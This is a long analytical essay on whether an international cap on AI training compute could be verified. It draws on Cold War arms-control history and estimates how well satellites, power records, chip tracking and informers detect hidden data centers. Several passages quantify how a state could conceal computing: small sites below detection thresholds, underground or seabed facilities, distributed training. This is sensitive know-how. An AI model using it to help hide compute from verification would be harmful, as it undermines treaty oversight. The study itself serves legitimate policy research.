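In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their medium- and long-range missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspection on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately didn't want them either. Coe and Vaynman cite government papers warning that inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defenses. The officials also concluded that without inspections they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. Verifying the freeze would have required more inspection than either country thought safe, and the proposal failed.

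In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement known as SALT I, which required no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union would check each other's compliance by satellite. Because satellites could see launchers but not reliably count missiles, the negotiators limited missile silos and submarines. This left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The same thing could happen with an AI cap that states verified from outside. It would probably limit large data centers, because satellites can see them, and leave unrestricted much of what determines how capable the AI inside is.

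Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes of the freeze proposal and SALT I to better satellites. Their appendix dates SALT I to 1979, fifteen years after the proposal, but it was signed in 1972, eight years after, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) correctly state in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so what had changed by 1972 was the quality of the pictures and how much officials trusted them.

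The military balance had changed too. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a large numerical disadvantage, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. By 1972 it had caught up in land-based missiles. Either change might have made a deal possible, and two negotiations are too few to separate their effects. The decision to limit launchers is better evidence for the theory, because it is hard to explain except by what the satellites could detect.

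### The INF Treaty and the factory gate

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the intermediate-range missiles that both sides were deploying in the early 1980s. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could reach Moscow within minutes. Both were small enough to travel on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape notice. To verify a ban, each side had to confirm that the other had destroyed its existing missiles and was not making new ones.

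In the first round of negotiations, which ended in 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any facility connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. As a treaty became more likely, American officials began to consider how the same rule would affect the United States. Soviet inspectors could have asked to see American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and advanced radar. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have entitled the inspectors to visit a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection altogether.

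One Soviet factory was an especially awkward case because it had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty would allow. The two looked alike from outside and had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. If inspectors opened every canister that left the plant, they would catch any SS-20s but also get a close look at the SS-25.

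The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ideas in late 1983, and by 1986 Sandia was working on specific designs and had built a full-scale test site. In the resulting system, which Coe and Vaynman describe, American inspectors waited at the exit of a Soviet missile factory. When a missile came out in its closed canister, an X-ray scanner measured the second stage, and the inspectors used the measurement to determine whether the missile was banned. They did not have to open the canister or enter the production halls. The Soviet Union in turn monitored one American plant.

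The treaty also allowed baseline and short-notice inspections, and each side could watch the other destroy its missiles. But it dropped the right to inspect anywhere at any time. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, and accepted this because they thought they could still detect enough.

In terms of the earlier worked example, the scanner lowered s, the severity of the tradeoff, and the negotiators also accepted a lower τ. The margin was so narrow that the Soviet side later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed.

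Soviet views of inspection changed as well. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on inspecting conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than protecting the country. By 1987 the head of the Soviet delegation was offering to let inspectors into the missile plants, which was more than the Americans wanted. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but internal papers from before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 suggest serious interest.

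The INF Treaty is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of an open deal that became possible when the transparency–security tradeoff eased. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of negotiations, which may have mattered as much as the scanner.

### Political change and opposition at home

Vaynman, one of the two scholars, has since written *Enemies in Agreement*, which gives domestic politics a much larger role. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest makes other states less sure what a rival will do. She counts about 225 agreements since 1713, a little more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

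Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival would cheat whenever it could. Intrusive monitoring would expose secrets for a deal that would probably fail. If the rival's leadership changes and the estimate falls to 50%, the same monitoring may be worth the exposure, even if the inspections are no better and the government doesn't believe the new leader is friendly. Vaynman gives the example of a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where President Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty three months later.

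The earlier model does not allow for such doubts about a rival's motives, but the two explanations are fairly compatible. The tradeoff determines how many secrets monitoring would expose, and political change affects how much exposure a government will accept. If Vaynman is right, an AI cap that looks hopeless under one pair of leaders might become negotiable under another without any advance in monitoring technology.

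Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* examines the record of nuclear test-ban talks and finds that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement. Coe and Vaynman trace the opposition in such debates to the transparency–security tradeoff. They see the debates mostly as disagreements about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter.

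Their own evidence complicates this answer, because they report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. When talks broke down over such a proposal, this showed that demanding inspections was politically useful, but not that the two sides would have reached a deal if inspectors had posed no risk.

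Domestic bargaining can also reduce the gains from a successful treaty. According to *Ratification Premium*, increases in weapons a treaty doesn't cover partly offset the cuts it requires. An AI cap could have the same result if a government won its military's support by promising more money for drones or missiles.

### Opposed aims and unwillingness to negotiate

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) thinks the rivals' conflicting goals are the obstacle to arms control. The United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it, and he believes diplomacy cannot reconcile these goals. He cites the 1972 treaty restricting missile defenses. American officials hoped it would remove a reason for the Soviet Union to build more offensive weapons, but the largest Soviet buildup came afterwards.

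In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can benefit even states that want opposite things. Hostility also doesn't explain why the interwar powers could limit battleships but not bombers. Egel and Vaynman add that states have reached agreements in bad times as well as good. The superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period, while Soviet violations of earlier agreements remained unresolved. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger on how long agreements last, since Russia later violated the INF Treaty and the United States withdrew from it during President Trump's first term.

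A government may also not want to negotiate at all. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that this problem comes before any question of inspection. A leader who seems eager for limits invites the other side to ask for political concessions in return, for instance over Ukraine. Cold War leaders did not feel the danger of nuclear war vividly until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and nothing comparable has happened since. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this reluctance because it assumes that a government can make an offer without penalty and without weakening its bargaining position. The reluctance may better explain the lack of an AI cap so far, because Washington and Beijing have not reached the stage of arguing about inspectors.

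New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had let each country inspect the other's bases, so they had already found a level of monitoring both could accept. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021, so keeping the limits in force would have required a new agreement between governments on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine.

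That seems to favor Weisiger's explanation, but by then the fear of exposure had also returned. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, President Putin said it was absurd to expect Russia to admit American inspectors while, by his account, the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Russia had accepted the same inspection rules in 2010, but the war had made it far more dangerous to reveal what inspectors might see.

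## Judging whether AI is too widely used to inspect

New START's inspectors examined weapons at military bases, but inspectors checking an AI cap might have to enter data centers where the same chips serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, although skeptics often conclude that states cannot limit a technology with as many civilian uses as AI. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why civilian uses ruin some agreements and barely affect others.

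### Two measures of a dual-use technology

A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications, and its distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell them apart. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether armed forces and companies develop it differently, where they put it, and how quickly a state could convert civilian equipment to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, whereas many military drones look just like commercial ones. When military and civilian equipment look alike, a state can break an agreement without hiding the equipment, so its rival needs closer monitoring to catch it.

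Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how many secrets monitoring exposes. Inspectors who examine one type of drone at a military base may find weaknesses that other drones share, and may see whatever else is kept there. In a civilian drone factory, they could learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

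In the earlier worked example, low distinguishability reduces the share of cheating that satellites and spies can detect on their own, so the inspected state has to open up more. High integration raises s, the military value the rival gains from each increase in detection. If a technology has both problems, there may be no level of monitoring that both states can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone.

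### What states agreed to limit

*Dual Use Deception* covers 24 weapons technologies. Five of them changed so much over time that each counts as two episodes, so there are 29 episodes in total, divided into four groups.

| Group | Telling uses apart | Integration | Episodes | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | Easy | Low | 2: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology until 1970 | Limits on both |
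| Detection constraint | Hard | Low | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology and early rockets | Intrusive inspection for nuclear and chemical technology, a narrow agreement on early biological weapons, nothing on the other three |
| Disclosure constraint | Easy | High | 16, including warships, aircraft, tanks and artillery | Limits on all 16, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
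| Dead zone | Hard | High | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system |

For the 16 technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used, states mostly relied on unilateral monitoring or restricted where and when inspectors could go. Egypt and Israel, for example, let inspectors verify weapon numbers only in certain zones.

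The pattern fits the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and one of their choices matters for AI. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart. Yet they group chemical technology with nuclear technology and put biotechnology in the dead zone, which matches how the negotiations turned out. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets inspectors into commercial plants, under rules that companies pushed to narrow to protect trade secrets. Heavy civilian use therefore doesn't rule out intrusive inspection, at least when the military uses are few.

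A technology can also move from one group to another. In 1962, US intelligence reported that the Soviet space program and the Soviet missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 its analysts could easily tell the two apart, because the military had put its missiles in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more than better satellites to remove the dual-use problem from SALT I. This is a third explanation for SALT I, besides the two already given, and one pair of negotiations can't settle which is right. But the missiles became easier to distinguish because of decisions about where to put them, and governments could make similar decisions about AI.

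### Anti-satellite weapons and nuclear plants

Space technology, by contrast, became more widely used and harder to sort into civilian and military. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for verification. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies had come to depend on satellites for targeting and navigation, and companies were beginning to sell satellite services.

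The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which some in Moscow feared could drop a nuclear bomb on the city. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to let the Soviet side verify this. They also suspected that Soviet satellites might hide weapons. Bad relations alone don't explain the failure, because the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments had signed the SALT II missile treaty that June.

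In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help but could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems, which is the transparency–security tradeoff. The administration also wanted to develop missile defenses in space, which a ban might have restricted, so its objection about verification may have been convenient as well as real.

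Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a weapons program looks much like a peaceful one until its last stages. An American official said in 1967 that a state could therefore often locate another's nuclear facilities without help, but could rarely tell what went on inside them without inspection. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries without nuclear weapons keep their civilian plants if they admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

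Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries accepted this because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military and economic activity. An inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they didn't mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

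The treaty shows that countries will let inspectors examine a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It is weaker evidence that the two leading rivals would let each other do so, because it did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to accept inspection of their own plants.

### The verdict on AI

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe concluded that AI belongs in the dead zone. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. Because armies and companies will use AI in many other things, states will fear that even limited access could reveal something valuable.

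This conclusion extends the theory to AI, which is not among the 24 technologies in the dataset. Those had to be weapons or vehicles that carry them. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers the same scores as technologies in the dead zone, but they leave them out of the dataset. States have had little reason to limit such technologies, so the lack of agreements on them doesn't show that inspection would have been too revealing.

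Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to regulate behavior instead of capabilities. Two states might agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, and each could watch for attacks without inspecting the other's models. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would do little to reassure anyone who fears that a rival will gain a decisive lead through AI or lose control of it.

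Vaynman and Volpe returned to the subject in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the essays use "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an international agency that would inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors, because inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognizable. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware, or keep them on separate networks.

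A watermark can identify a military system, but its absence doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a state hiding a weapon would leave the mark off. The cartel would still need some way to examine systems that states claim are civilian. Vaynman and Volpe write that the cartel can work only if a cheater can't keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if the rules don't expose damaging corporate information. The cartel would therefore face much the same tradeoff as a treaty.

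Other contributors weigh openness differently. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger is greatest while states don't know how far their rivals have got, which is a reason to accept some exposure. Karl Mueller warns that openness may calm a rival but also tends to improve its ability to attack, and he lists hiding AI facilities among the possible defenses. A state that hides its data centers can't easily prove that it is obeying a cap. James Fearon thinks Washington and Beijing may share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make chemical and biological weapons. But he expects the dual-use problem to be far worse than it was for nuclear technology, because wide scientific access to AI probably brings enormous benefits and forbidden work would be very hard to monitor.

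### What is visible from outside

The collection's editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Yet in the same volume Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposes verifying rules on frontier AI with a system modeled on the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. He starts with hardware, which could be tracked because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are behind most advanced AI chips, and the largest training clusters need conspicuous amounts of construction and electricity. China may make more of its own chips, which could complicate tracking. Brundage thinks tracking could still work as long as the most advanced chip factories remain so expensive that others can notice them wherever they are.

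A chip can also do only a limited number of operations per second, so a state that accounts for most of its chips' work can hide at most the remainder, which Brundage calls "dark compute". If a state has 100,000 H100s and accounts for 95% of their work, the same arithmetic as before shows that the other 5% could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, well under a limit of 10²⁶. With a million chips, the same 5% could exceed the limit, so a state has to account for a larger share of its chips' work as its stock grows.

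Brundage accepts that outsiders can't see everything. A country may control chips located in another country, better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and external signs alone probably won't show whether computing is civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe agree on that last point and differ from Brundage mainly over whether verification has to begin by separating civilian AI from military AI.

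Some of the more pessimistic arguments contain the same confusion. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rates nuclear weapons as observable because of their materials and AI as unobservable because it is software, which compares the inputs of one technology with the output of the other. The chips used for AI are physical too, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, expects verification to be straightforward for large AI data centers because intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

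Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that neither inspection nor ceilings could work, even for computing time, trained models and engineers. In a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote, they note that one model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in inventory for an inspector to find. This is a strong objection to a cap on uses but a weak one to a cap on chips. Their own policy of denying China advanced hardware also depends on knowing where chips go. They show how badly that can fail with a 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A rival that watched only the known data centers could miss chips like these.

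### Where each kind of cap belongs

A cap on a state's whole compute stock covers every AI chip, whoever uses it, so monitors don't have to tell military chips from civilian ones. For the largest sites, this makes the cap most like the limits on warships and aircraft, which states monitored from outside or with restricted inspections. However, satellites can't count the chips inside a building, and small sites are harder to find. The cap would also restrict hospitals and businesses, whereas the Washington treaty did not limit merchant ships.

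A cap on training runs is harder to verify because a data center doing one forbidden run may look much the same from outside as one doing thousands of permitted jobs. Monitors would need information from inside the data center, and Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. This currently puts the cap in the dead zone.

Governments could make AI easier to inspect by separating the sites, as they once separated missiles from space rockets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities and from other kinds of computing, and rates the second separation as highly feasible within one to two years. If states allowed large runs only at such sites, inspection would resemble nuclear safeguards more closely. But the armed forces would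 have to do their large runs there too, or those runs would escape the cap. The sites would still contain algorithmic know-how, which is probably worth more to a rival than the reactor technology West Germany worried about.

Limits on military uses fall in the dead zone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may often trust their intelligence agencies to find a rival's military AI facilities, but adds that some dangerous uses may have no recognizable facility. It also offers a speculative idea for chips that lock themselves when they detect that they are operating a military drone. An army would have good reason to disable such a chip or buy a different one.

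A cap on capability has a similar problem, even if it applies to both civilian and military systems, because inspectors would have to test the models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method yet shows what harm an AI system could do before the harm occurs, so a state might hand over its most valuable models for testing and still fail to convince its rival that it is complying.

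## Setting what the monitoring must detect

A cap on training runs is easier to state in numbers than a cap on capability. But an intelligence agency policing a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need to know how large a violation matters, and how reliably and how early it must detect one.

### From a ceiling to a detection requirement

The size of violation that monitoring must detect depends on what the states fear. If they fear an AI system that nobody can control, a single forbidden run may be enough to cause the harm, even if the state responsible lags far behind in everything else. If each mainly fears the other's lead, a secret project matters only if it could overtake the declared ones. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which summarizes a scenario for a joint US–China regime, reports an estimate that a cheater hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive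 advantage. A state worried about its rival's lead might accept that, but one worried about losing control of AI might not, since even a small hidden stock of computing power can support a run that exceeds most of the proposed limits.

Coe and Vaynman's model sets a minimum chance of detection, but it counts time in rounds rather than the months a government has to plan in. Useful warning time is the time a cheater spends building a site and training an AI model, minus the time the other side needs to confirm an alarm and act on it. As Daley pointed out, an alarm gives no warning if it comes after the cheater has trained and copied the AI model.

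Suppose that monitors have a 10% chance of noticing a hidden site in any given month, and that governments need six months to confirm the finding and respond. Governments then have no chance of stopping a one-month run at a site that already exists. If the run takes nine and a half months, monitors have three and a half months to notice the site in time, which gives governments a 31% chance of stopping the run. If the cheater must first do a year of visible building work, the chances rise to 52% for the short run and 80% for the long one. A year is a fairly cautious assumption, because the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months.

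On these invented numbers, a site finished before the agreement is much more dangerous than one begun after it. Response time also matters a great deal, since cutting it from six months to three would raise the 31% to 50%, about as much as nearly doubling the monthly chance of detection would.

### What a rival can see from outside

Large data centers are easy to spot. The research group Epoch AI maps them, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its analysts use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, and from that how much power the chips use. They estimate that 80% of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

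That is impressive for a method that uses commercial photographs, but the uncertainty is still large. Epoch AI had six power estimates for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), before settling on 147 MW. The gap between the highest and lowest is about five times what 10,000 H100s need. A state might therefore be able to leave 10,000 chips out of its declaration without building a secret site, if its rival could judge the known sites only from above.

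FAS considers ordinary satellite images well suited to tracking construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, and its study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. In one of its cases, a company in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data center were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations. Analysts could catch the exaggeration because they already knew where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that satellites probably can't tell AI data centers from other kinds. Infrared images may still show which buildings are running, since constant operation and cooling keep a data center's temperature within a narrow range all day.

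Public records fill some of the gaps. At xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, permits covered 15 gas turbines, but photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Those photographs were taken from a chartered airplane, and a rival state could not send one over a secret site. Access to permits also depends on local publication rules, and a government that wanted to hide a data center would be unlikely to publish its permits.

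Outsiders have located only part of the world's AI computing in this way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset of more than 500 systems captured 10–20% of what existed. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its own database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and both depend on how hard a small team looked, mostly in the United States. An intelligence agency should do better, but few of the companies in the database were trying to hide.

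Electricity supply can also help reveal a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* compares the power needs of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to those of a small city, and notes that transmission lines on that scale are visible even in public satellite images. Smaller loads are harder to interpret, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. A rival needs the state's cooperation or a spy to read the utility's records.

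Investigators can also use sales records to trace the chips themselves instead of looking for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic figure, reporting that the two governments together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Even then, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips would be missing, enough to do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under ten days at the rate used earlier.

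That leaves human sources and intercepted messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence as one of six layers of verification and treats satellite images only as a supplement to those layers. Intelligence can be gathered without permission, but Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear and note that third parties have trouble checking it. They are similarly unsure about whistleblowers, whose effectiveness depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person at a hidden site had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% with a staff of 200 and 39% with a staff of 50. The chance per person may be far lower where informers risk prison.

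### The smallest site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can still mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW, if nobody is deliberately hiding them. They base this mainly on cooling. A site of that size could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters but would usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits entirely into a 12-meter container.

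The figure comes from a test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. In the available sample, the software recognized every data center above 10 MW and none below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the threshold rests on this single analysis. The test shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but smaller sites may also be detectable with more effort or with methods that intelligence agencies don't disclose.

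The figure could also be too optimistic. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which probably puts some of these buildings above 10 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. A search of a whole country also has to rule out unrelated buildings. If software examined a million of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have a thousand false leads to investigate.

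Deliberate concealment makes this much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the extreme case of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that the site's heat would rarely be noticeable at the surface, but that outsiders would have a good chance of spotting the ships and shipyards needed to build it.

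Keeping such a site running would also be hard. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults require hands-on repair. Repair visits would give monitors more chances to detect the site after construction ended. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would find it easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, so the main danger is probably not at sea.

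### How low a cap could go

If sites of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents can escape notice, the largest of them could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. This assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip, as in the earlier calculation, or 4 × 10¹⁸ a second for the whole site. The assumed rate is realistic, since it would give Meta's 16,384 chips 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those 54 days, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the complete Llama 3.1 run.

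| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Even if no state can hide more than 10,000 chips, unilateral monitoring alone could not police a cap of 10²⁵, because a hidden site of that size would exceed it within a month. A cap of 10²⁶ is borderline. Exceeding it would take most of a year, which might be long enough for an informer to come forward, but satellites would add little if the site was built before the agreement began. Exceeding 10²⁷ would take eight years, and few governments would wait that long for one model. The lowest cap that outsiders could police with some confidence is therefore somewhere between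 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, but if a determined state can hide 100,000 chips, even 10²⁷ is borderline.

Several existing proposals are stricter than that. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with a firm ceiling. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, one above 10²⁵, and the draft treaty on superintelligence above 10²⁴. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released in 2025. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would permit runs about 15 times as large as GPT-5's. It might slow the next stage of the race, but it would not hold AI at its 2025 level or return it to an earlier one.

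### Why the limit keeps rising

Satellites detect heat and buildings, so the smallest site they can detect is one that draws about 10 MW, regardless of its computing capacity. If newer chips do three times as much work per watt as the H100, a 10 MW site holds the equivalent of 30,000 H100s and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days. Using fewer bits per number also speeds up training. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, twice the figure assumed here. If the chips achieved the same 40% of that peak, every time in the table would halve.

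A cheater could also spread training across many small sites. Rahman finds that developers could train large models this way, though much less efficiently at the largest scales. This is still mostly a projection. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

Better algorithms weaken the cap even if the cheater's hardware never changes. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 10²⁵ after a little over three years to keep out the same systems. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could then exceed it in a month instead of ten. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that any such agreement will eventually fail this way, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding enough hardware to do it. Its scenario treats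 a deal as a way to gain a decade or two.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, with far less computing. The draft treaty would therefore forbid training existing models further with more than 10²³ FLOP. At the same rate as before, 100 chips could exceed that limit in 29 days. That many chips fit in a container, and no satellite will find them. This part of a cap would have to depend on informers, preventing the theft of powerful models, or controls over the chips themselves.

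Delay also makes the task harder. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If a state can hide a fixed share of that capacity, the hidden stock at the start of an agreement would more than triple with each year of negotiation.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared computing was used as claimed from checking that there is no undeclared computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise groups methods for finding covert projects separately. When computing is declared, inspectors have an address and a specific claim to test. The claim that nothing is undeclared covers a whole country, and perhaps data centers it controls abroad, so an honest state has nothing specific it can show to prove it.

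A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that nothing is there if the search was likely to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site. If its search would have found such a site 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance drops to about 5%. If the search would have succeeded only 30% of the time, the chance drops to about 15%. Nobody knows the success rate for small, well-hidden sites, so each government can assume one that fits its suspicions. American analysts had the same problem when assessing Iraq's weapons programs before 2003.

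Inspections could raise the success rate, but inspectors would have to visit places that probably have nothing to do with AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence suggests that they might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. A suspicious rival could then ask to inspect mines and military bases, and would learn something at each site even if it found no chips, a difficulty that also arose with Saddam's palaces.

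The alternative, which Brundage proposes, is to account for chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this works, monitors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach those sites afterwards. The hidden stock would then shrink as old chips failed. But the initial count would have to be extremely accurate. An error of 1% in 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for twenty sites of a size that outsiders can barely detect. To get the error even that low, each state would have to declare what it owns and let its rival check.

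## Listing what a count of chips and data centers reveals

If two states agreed to track chips from the factory onward, each would first have to declare the chips it already has. A full inventory would list the number and type of chips at every site, the site's address and owner, its network links and power supply, its outages, and how busy its chips are. Inspectors checking a cap on a state's total computing power mainly need the chip numbers and the addresses. The other entries would help them catch false declarations or check a cap on training runs. Every entry also gives the rival some information beyond what verification requires.

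### From a chip count to a date

A count shows how fast a state could mobilize. At the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a million H100-equivalents would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results*, from the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, describes 35–45% of peak speed as common, which gives a range of 26 to 33 days.

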